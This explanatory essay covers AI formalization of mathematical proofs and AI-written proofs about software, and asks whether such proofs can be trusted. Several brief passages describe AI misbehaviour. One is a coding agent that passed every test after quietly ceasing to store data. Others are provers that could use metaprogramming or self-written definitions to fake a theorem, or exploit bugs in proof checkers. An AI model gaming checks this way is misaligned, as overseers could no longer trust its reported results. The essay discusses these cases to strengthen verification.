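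Taylor, the mathematician who learned to read formal statements in about ten hours, saw AI formalization quickly become practical. In February 2026 he found it difficult to get an AI system to formalize a research paper, and the code it produced was very poor. Even so, he and a collaborator had two of their papers in Lean within a month. By November the process was much easier, and more than a dozen people in his field had verified papers of their own. One colleague who had never used Lean before March had since produced several million lines of it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked in September that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, just as nobody needs to write Python by hand.

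### Formalizing proofs that people already had

Earlier formalizations took years. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres in three dimensions, using computer calculations that were hard to check by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that formalizing that proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The Liquid Tensor Experiment checked a recent theorem that the mathematician Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) dates the project from December 2020 to July 2022 and lists about 25 contributors.

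Hales considers autoformalization a practical reality as of 2026. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are, with people helping whenever its AI got stuck. In March 2026 it formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing the 8-dimensional case. The 24-dimensional proof was about 500,000 lines long, later cut to 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 textbooks.

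Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger job. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer had found a serious gap in his earlier version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project in 2024 to formalize a proof in Lean, and expected it to take years. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a proof in 11 days, as Anthropic announced the following month. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The run used about six billion output tokens.

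The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab had built. According to DAPLab (2026), the platform organizes a project as a tree of statements connected by Lean proofs. An agent can see which statements still need proofs and pick one. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent can use a lemma without waiting for Lean to process the lemma's proof. It also describes each statement in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

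Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of that project. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. AI agents wrote all the other statements. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They also built on a good deal of human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib throughout, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another existing one.

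Formalizing smaller results no longer takes a company's resources. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal AI subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

All these proofs existed on paper before an AI formalized them, and their theorems had short, well-understood statements. Engineers who want to verify a program may have neither a proof to follow nor a statement to prove. But the 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture were the same kind of labour as the person-years that the seL4 team spent in Isabelle. The Fermat project suggests that AI can now do most of that labour when it has a clear target.

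### Theorems that nobody had proved

By early 2026, AI systems were also contributing to proofs of open problems. Lean FRO's timeline for January mentions proofs of several problems posed by Paul Erdős, which people and AI produced together. Proofs in ordinary language took longer to confirm. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test, and acknowledged that it was hard to tell without expert review whether the attempts were correct.

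In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no `sorry`, so none of the proofs has a gap. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

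The next month an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, ν its viscosity, p its pressure (divided by density) and f an external force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the system proved a smooth force can make the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in a finite time, while the fluid's energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D of the official problem, either of which is enough to solve it. The proof does not settle whether this can happen without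 an external force.

The force that would produce any smooth, volume-conserving motion is easy to calculate by rearranging the equation. It is hard to find a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth, because the other terms must grow enormously and still almost cancel. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster.

On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that the equations always behave well and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents soon solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it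 in 17 more hours, about a sixth of the total time. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, over twenty times as many as the Fermat project used. People have since disputed whether the formal statement matches the written theorem. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) thought it remarkable that OpenAI had published the Lean proof together with the readable one, given how tedious formalization had been until very recently.

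### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published new results on hundreds of open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results this time came from a single prompt to a single agent, rather than from a large number of agents.

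*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figure that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, which would be about 6% of the problems OpenAI tried. Another 27% solve special cases. The paper estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the true cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still small compared with a mathematician's salary.

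About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, so Lean has checked fewer than 45% of the headline results. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the corollaries. Within about a month, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Mathematicians still have to read the arguments in the remaining papers without Lean code.

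### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported, correctly, that neither people nor AI had brought a solution any closer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found together. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta.

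Alpöge did much more than type a prompt. He traces the work from 6 October and writes that he steered it towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's version relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a root is repeated, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Claude worked out how to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. By then Alpöge was relying on Claude for mathematics that he says he has little mastery of.

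He released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and he considered it unreadable. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the entire 62-gigabyte exported proof in just over three minutes, using 64 processor threads.

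Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude. It was less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems. The length of an AI-written proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard the theorem was to prove, and the 13-million-line Fermat proof may also shrink.

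Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. De Millo and his co-authors argued in 1979 that people would never trust a long formal proof that nobody reads. Lean users accepted this proof within a day, but experts had already vetted its one-line statement in Mathlib.

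## Have the gains in mathematics carried over to software?

Proofs about software tend to be shallow and very long. Suppose a program reads a message of n bytes, one at a time, and an engineer wants to prove that it never reads past the end. She looks for a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the loop starts and still holds after each pass. Here it is that the position i is at most n. This holds at the start, when i is 0. The program reads a byte only if i is less than n and then adds one to i, so i is still at most n afterwards, whatever the length of the message. But a real library may have thousands of loops, pointers and error paths that need arguments like this one, and the arguments have to be compatible, because each function relies on what other functions guarantee.

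Software proofs also assume more. Anthropic reported that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A proof about a program also needs a description of the processor, the operating system and often a compiler. A popular library may also change every week, whereas a theorem stays the same. An AI system that was good at number theory could still have been bad at software proofs.

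The largest test so far suggests that they have. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points, which are short test functions that take an arbitrary string of bytes and pass it to the library. The fuzzer calls an entry point repeatedly with different bytes and checks for crashes. If a billion calls cause no crash, the developers know only that those particular inputs didn't cause one.

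Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about all inputs. In outline, each statement has this form:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on x.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote proofs in Rocq that the entry points exit normally on every input below a size limit, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of an array) and no failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 inputs below the limit, so fuzzing could not try them all.

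The project used tests that the developers of the 123 libraries had already written, so nobody had to work out from scratch what each library should do. Some of these tests contain assertions, which are lines that stop the program if a stated condition is false. A test might encode some data, decode the result and assert that it matches the original. Proving that the assertion never fails then proves that decoding reverses encoding. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several such properties in the project, including idempotence (doing an operation twice has the same effect as doing it once) and agreement with a reference implementation. For an entry point without assertions, the theorem establishes only that the program does not fail in the ways listed above, and a library can give wrong answers without failing.

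### Why the proofs are about compiled code

The theorems describe the machine instructions a compiler produces, not the C code programmers write. A proof about C code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes in translating it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that machine code needs a simpler formal model than source code, and that one model can cover programs from many compilers and languages.

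Proving properties of compiled code also avoids much of what Donaldson called the problem of tools, because macros, dialects and build systems are gone after compilation. But the proofs are longer, because one line of C can become several instructions, and a named variable becomes a register or an address whose meaning the prover must reconstruct.

The project used RISC-V, an open processor design with a relatively simple instruction set, and musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Its world model covers a single-threaded program, with all its library code in one file, running on a machine with a fixed amount of memory. The model also includes a formal description of how Linux behaves. It does not cover programs that share data between threads.

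Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. That is almost fourteen times the length of the Fermat formalization. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

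The effort is hard to compare with the seL4 team's because the seL4 proof established much more than the absence of crashes. AI-written proofs can also be far longer than necessary, as the shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. Even so, no team of people could have written proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, even short ones. The project greatly eases the problems of proof size and the shortage of skilled people.

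It also avoids part of the problem of algorithms. An AI system finds invariants that cover all the states at once, instead of searching through them as a model checker does, and the kernel only has to check the proof. The amount of computing then depends on how hard the proof is to find and how long it is, and 180 million lines still take time to check.

### Bugs, failures and limits

An attempt to prove a false statement can be useful, because the prover gets stuck where the program goes wrong. If the loop at the start of this section tested whether i was at most n, instead of less than n, the invariant would fail on the last pass, and the engineer would know which input makes the loop read one byte too many.

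OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the memory set aside for the data. Others were logic errors. Anthropic wrote that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Since OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries, this is good evidence that the proofs can catch bugs that fuzzing misses, at least where Claude could complete them.

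Claude failed to prove some targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these, along with proofs for targets whose code needed no changes. The 239 entry points are therefore only the successes, so they do not give a success rate. Some of the proofs apply to a library only after Claude's fixes. The total is also small compared with what OSS-Fuzz covers. For a separate security benchmark, Anthropic uses roughly 7,000 entry points from about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and 239 would be about 3% of those.

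The most serious limit for ordinary users is that the proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with glibc, a different standard C library that the program loads when it starts. The theorems therefore do not cover the copy of libexpat on a typical laptop, which consists of different instructions, but they are still strong evidence about it. A faulty array index in the C code would usually cause trouble on RISC-V as well as on x86 or ARM, so a proof that no such trouble occurs on RISC-V makes the fault unlikely. The proof cannot rule out a bug in glibc or an error that the x86 compiler introduces.

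The project also addressed more than crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to the published standard for the format. Fonseca mentions proofs that a sandbox built on xv6, a small operating system for teaching, isolates what runs inside it. Proponents of proof-based AI safety want to put this kind of software around a model.

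### From RISC-V to laptops and phones

Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Leip explains that this is harder than with musl on RISC-V because even a very simple C program tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins. During this start-up, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two strings. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including four branches. The version glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, with 45 jumps and 12 return points, because its designers optimized it for speed.

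The proof covers the process from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Zellic began the work in mid-September, using AI models guided by human experts. The theorem has many conditions, including that the processor is the model Zellic used, the kernel does not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the process. The theorem also permits the program to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as it then does nothing it shouldn't. These conditions are reasonable for a research preview, though a customer with a different processor would need more proofs.

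Google DeepMind then attempted something much more ambitious. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs covered its machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. In June, Lean FRO (2026) had already described Signal Shot, a public effort to verify the same protocol and its Rust code in Lean. The partners were Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark works on the project.

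These theorems concern secrecy and identity. They include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the protocol can become secure again after such a theft. To prove either property, the agents had to connect a mathematical argument about what an attacker can learn to the individual instructions the phone executes. Chaudhuri and colleagues say these are the first proofs to link such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

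In AlphaProof Code, people guide one agent as it writes specifications in Lean. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. Someone does have to read the specifications and processor descriptions that the proofs rest on. These total about 26,000 lines, which is 1/250 the length of the proofs but three times the length of seL4's C code.

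### From exercises to a compression library

Only a year earlier, AI systems struggled with much smaller programs. Benchmarks such as VERINA, CLEVER and VeriBench tested whether a model could write short programs in Lean together with specifications and proofs. VeriBench had 113 tasks, most of them simple drills and textbook algorithms. A program has to compile before anyone can prove anything about it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, wrote Lean code that compiled for 12.5% of the tasks.

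Harder benchmarks followed. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) takes 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Rust systems that people had already verified with a tool called Verus. In December 2025, the paper still described it as an open question whether language models could reason rigorously about code correctness. By May 2026, a summary on the site ScienceToStartup reported that Claude Code had high success rates on CLEVER, both at writing specifications and at verifying programs from start to finish. Small exercises like CLEVER's no longer reveal much about the best systems.

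In February 2026, a general-purpose AI model with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the original's test suite, and the model then proved it correct. The result surprised many specialists. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota the following month, De Moura (2026) said that this "was not expected to be possible yet".

Kim Morrison led the project, and Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, explains its central theorem. If a user compresses any data at any compression setting and then decompresses the result, she gets back exactly what she started with. In symbols, for all data d and settings s,

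decompress(compress(d, s)) = d

This specification is good because it is short and anyone can see why it matters, but it is weak by itself. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. A program that uses a private format no other software can open also satisfies it. The test suite helps to exclude both.

Later testing of lean-zip with a fuzzer and with Claude found only two bugs. One, in a part of the code that had no specification, let an attacker tie up the program with a malicious file. The other was a memory error in the C++ runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. Neither bug contradicted a theorem, because the proofs did not cover the code where the bugs were, but such bugs can still help an attacker.

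Writing a new program in Lean avoids the problem of tools, since the program and the proofs are in the same language, but it does not help anyone who has to keep using the C version. For existing kinds of project, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, which a compiler researcher published in April 2026, gives the best comparison of effort. It describes a 7,800-line correctness proof for CertiRocq, a verified compiler, that Claude Code wrote in about 96 hours with little human help. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. This is one person's experience, but few other estimates involve the same person and similar work in both cases.

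### Sixteen fixes from a few short prompts

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), the model described the code in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling how a system moves from one state to the next. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes to the code, which fixed ordinary bugs and race conditions (faults that appear only when events happen in a certain order).

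Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to the conclusion that the toolkit is now verified. Claude read code in one language and wrote a description of it in another, so any theorem is about the description. For example, the toolkit might call a user-supplied function that calls the toolkit again before the first call has finished. If Claude's description assumes that this never happens, a proof based on it can be valid even though the real program fails.

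They cite a benchmark called SysMoBench as evidence that this happens in practice. Its developers asked Claude for a TLA+ description of how Etcd, a database, implements Raft, an algorithm that lets several computers agree on a sequence of events. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. Descriptions from the leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

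This may not matter much for finding bugs, since a developer can check whether each of the 16 changes fixes something, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to dismiss. But it matters a great deal for a safety guarantee, because nobody notices the cases that the description leaves out.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) took a more careful approach. Opus 5.5 translated functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean line by line. Before trying to prove anything, agents ran each translation and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A different agent reviewed the work.

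One of their examples calculates how many numbers are in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, the formula gives 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. C's unsigned numbers start again from zero when they pass a maximum, here just under 2^64, and the Lean copy reproduces this. A proof that used ordinary whole numbers, as a mathematician would, could miss a bug that occurs only when the numbers wrap around.

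By November the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean, and 4,071 functions had passed review. The work covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The comparison of outputs can still miss differences that the test inputs don't reveal, so these proofs provide less assurance about the real program than the proofs about compiled code do.

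Other teams close the gap with another proof or with a fixed set of translation rules. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, began with a model of its rules for how much money accounts must hold in reserve. Trying to prove properties of the model exposed a design bug before anyone had written the code. The team later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how a tool called Aeneas translates Rust code from the company's cryptographic library into a Lean model. AI agents help prove that the model agrees with a formal version of the published standard. If one of Aeneas's rules is faulty, its developers can correct it once and translate everything again, whereas an AI translator could make a different mistake in each function.

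### Repairing proofs when programs change

Re-verifying seL4 after a small change could be slow, as De Millo and his co-authors had predicted for programs in general. AI seems well suited to this work because the proof assistant reports which proofs fail after an edit and where they fail. The AI can also use the old proof, which usually contains most of the ideas needed for the new one.

Ilya Sergey's work on Move, a programming language for blockchains, is an early example. He used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof about Move's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that prevents unsafe references to memory. Lean FRO reports that this took 27 days, compared with an estimate of five to six months without AI, and credits Claude with repairing proofs during the project. Definitions change constantly while such a proof is being written, so quick repair probably accounts for a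 good part of the time saved. But Sergey decided throughout what the definitions should be, which makes this a different task from repairing a proof for a library after years of other people's edits.

Better automation may also reduce the number of repairs. Lean now has a tactic called `grind`, which collects known facts, merges expressions that must be equal and looks for consequences. A proof that leaves the details to `grind` can survive a small edit, because the tactic works them out again each time. `grind` borrows ideas from logical solvers, which are brittle, so it may sometimes fail after a harmless change. An agent can then fill in the missing steps.

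Proof checking also has to keep pace with changes to the code. Volunteers, academics and Amazon engineers are verifying parts of Rust's standard library in a public contest. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that they had to improve compilation performance before it was practical to run thousands of proofs in the project's automatic checks. If checking takes hours, developers will be tempted to skip it for urgent fixes, and once they do, the proof no longer covers the code that people run.

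Proofs about compiled code may need the most repair. When a programmer edits one line of C or installs a new version of the compiler, the instructions can move to different addresses and use different registers. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to particular compiled files, so every new release needs a new proof. Repeating a few weeks of AI work for each release might be affordable for the most important libraries. Fonseca warns that AI companies currently subsidize this work, and that developers may return to cheaper, less thorough methods if prices rise.

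Proofs can also make changes to code safer. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly ceasing to store the data, and the new version still passed every test. A proof checker would have rejected it if the agent had been required to prove that the new version behaved like the old one, and if the definition of equivalent behavior had included keeping the data. Harmonic has used its Aristotle system on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to Fonseca, Aristotle fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

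## Can a proof written by an AI be trusted?

Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof about libsignal, because a small checker is supposed to reject any false proof, whoever wrote it. But in July 2026, Lean's kernel and a second checker written by a different programmer both accepted a false proof. People who rely on an AI's proof therefore have to trust the checker and several other things, though not the AI itself.

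### What people still have to trust

| What people must trust | How it can fail | What catches the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | It means something other than what its readers think | People who read it, including the definitions it uses |
| The axioms | The proof assumes the hard part, or assumes a contradiction | A command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on |
| The kernel | A programming mistake lets it accept a false proof | Other kernels, preferably ones with soundness proofs of their own |
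| The surrounding tools | Code inside the proof changes what the screen displays or what the kernel receives | Rechecking an exported copy of the proof in a separate program |
| The compiler and runtime | The checker's source code is right, but the program that runs is faulty | Checkers written in different programming languages |

A kernel's reliability also depends on the logic it implements, and Hales begins his October 2026 account of whether Lean is reliable there. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Zermelo's set theory avoids this contradiction by restricting which sets mathematicians may form, and type theory avoids it by making such a set a syntax error. Lean uses a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. To reassure mathematicians used to set theory,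 Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates ordinary set theory into this calculus, and a version of the calculus back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version of the calculus would therefore produce one in set theory with those axioms, and decades of work have found none there. This is good evidence that the logic is consistent, but it does not show that programmers implemented it correctly.

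The axioms are easier to audit. Lean's manual describes three standard ones as benign and explains what it means if a proof depends on any other. One such axiom marks a gap left by `sorry`. Another shows that Lean ran compiled code and accepted the output as fact, so the whole compiler must also be trusted. A custom axiom makes the theorem conditional on that axiom. Even the axiom of choice, which is standard, can matter to an engineer. It lets a proof establish that something exists without giving any way to compute it, so the theorem may be correct but not provide the working algorithm the engineer wanted.

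Correct code can still fail because of a fault in its compiler or runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes a result that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports that a memory error in the Lean runtime affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Lean's official kernel also runs on that runtime, so a fault there can matter to every theorem.

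### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on his blog Xena for anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean". The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. As an example of a mismatch, he writes Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The line compiles, but the claim is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement, but mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous.

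Buzzard thinks mathematicians who know Lean can usually spot such errors, but some statements rest on a great many definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The start-up Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. That reasoning is persuasive if errors are accidental, but much less so if the prover also writes the definitions and would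 benefit from a list that is too broad.

Even if a formally proved theorem matches the written theorem, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one.

Buzzard then asks whether the code compiles. When Anthropic invited him to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands, such as deleting files, while it compiles. His machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people compiled the library for the Riemann hypothesis and obtained the same exported proof.

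The last two questions are whether the code proves the statement that people have read, and whether the proof is valid. Code that compiles can still prove a different statement, because Lean lets a file contain programs that change how Lean interprets the rest of the file. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to create convenient notation, but a dishonest prover could use it to make the theorem on the screen mean something other than what it appears to mean.

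A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the AI supplies a separate solution file. In de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, for example, the challenge is to name a number and prove that it is greater than 37, and the solution offers 38. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge. According to its page on Reservoir, a site for Lean packages, it also allows only axioms on a permitted list and can run a second kernel. Lean's manual calls Comparator combined with external checkers the "gold standard" for high-risk cases such as prize competitions and unaligned AI.

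To check the Riemann proof, volunteers isolated the theorem's statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. Several kernels then accepted the exported proof.

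Less famous proofs rarely get this much attention. *The Footprint Moved*, by the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Under a newer version of Lean, the axioms listed for eight theorems also included one that the pages had left out. More kernels would not have caught the thirteen overstatements, because kernels check the Lean files and not the text of the web pages.

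### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold. Anything follows from a falsehood, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

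De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to nested inductive types, which are data types that contain collections of themselves, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel omitted one check on such definitions. Another part of Lean, which translates what users type, makes that check, but a metaprogram can bypass it and send a definition straight to the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura called suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because a kernel that needs other software to filter its input no longer offers the protection that justifies having a kernel.

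The failure of the second checker, nanoda, is more troubling for the optimists. Chris Bailey wrote this kernel independently in Rust, and it did not have Lean's bug. But the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and his proof relied on both. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will accept only one in a million. This calculation works for accidental errors, but not for a proof that someone has built to exploit the weaknesses of both checkers. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

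Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find other mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all the ones de Moura lists, but Lean's release notes for 21 August describe another kernel bug that nanoda also had. The notes also mention faults in Lean's memory management and in an arithmetic library. Kernels built without those components would avoid these faults.

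Some faults lie outside the kernel's logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in a low-level function for cutting up text. The bug caused Lean to display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

Tools other than Lean have soundness bugs too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a proposal for philanthropists, reports that a search with a frontier cybersecurity model found confirmed soundness bugs in four of five popular tools: z3, a logical solver; Kani and Verus, which verify Rust programs; and Rocq, the proof assistant that checked Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The search found none in ACL2, a proof assistant based on the language Lisp, but one person's search is weak evidence that ACL2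 has none. Claude's proofs aren't necessarily wrong, because a bug matters only to a proof that depends on it, but people should recheck them after each fix to Rocq.

### Provers that might cheat

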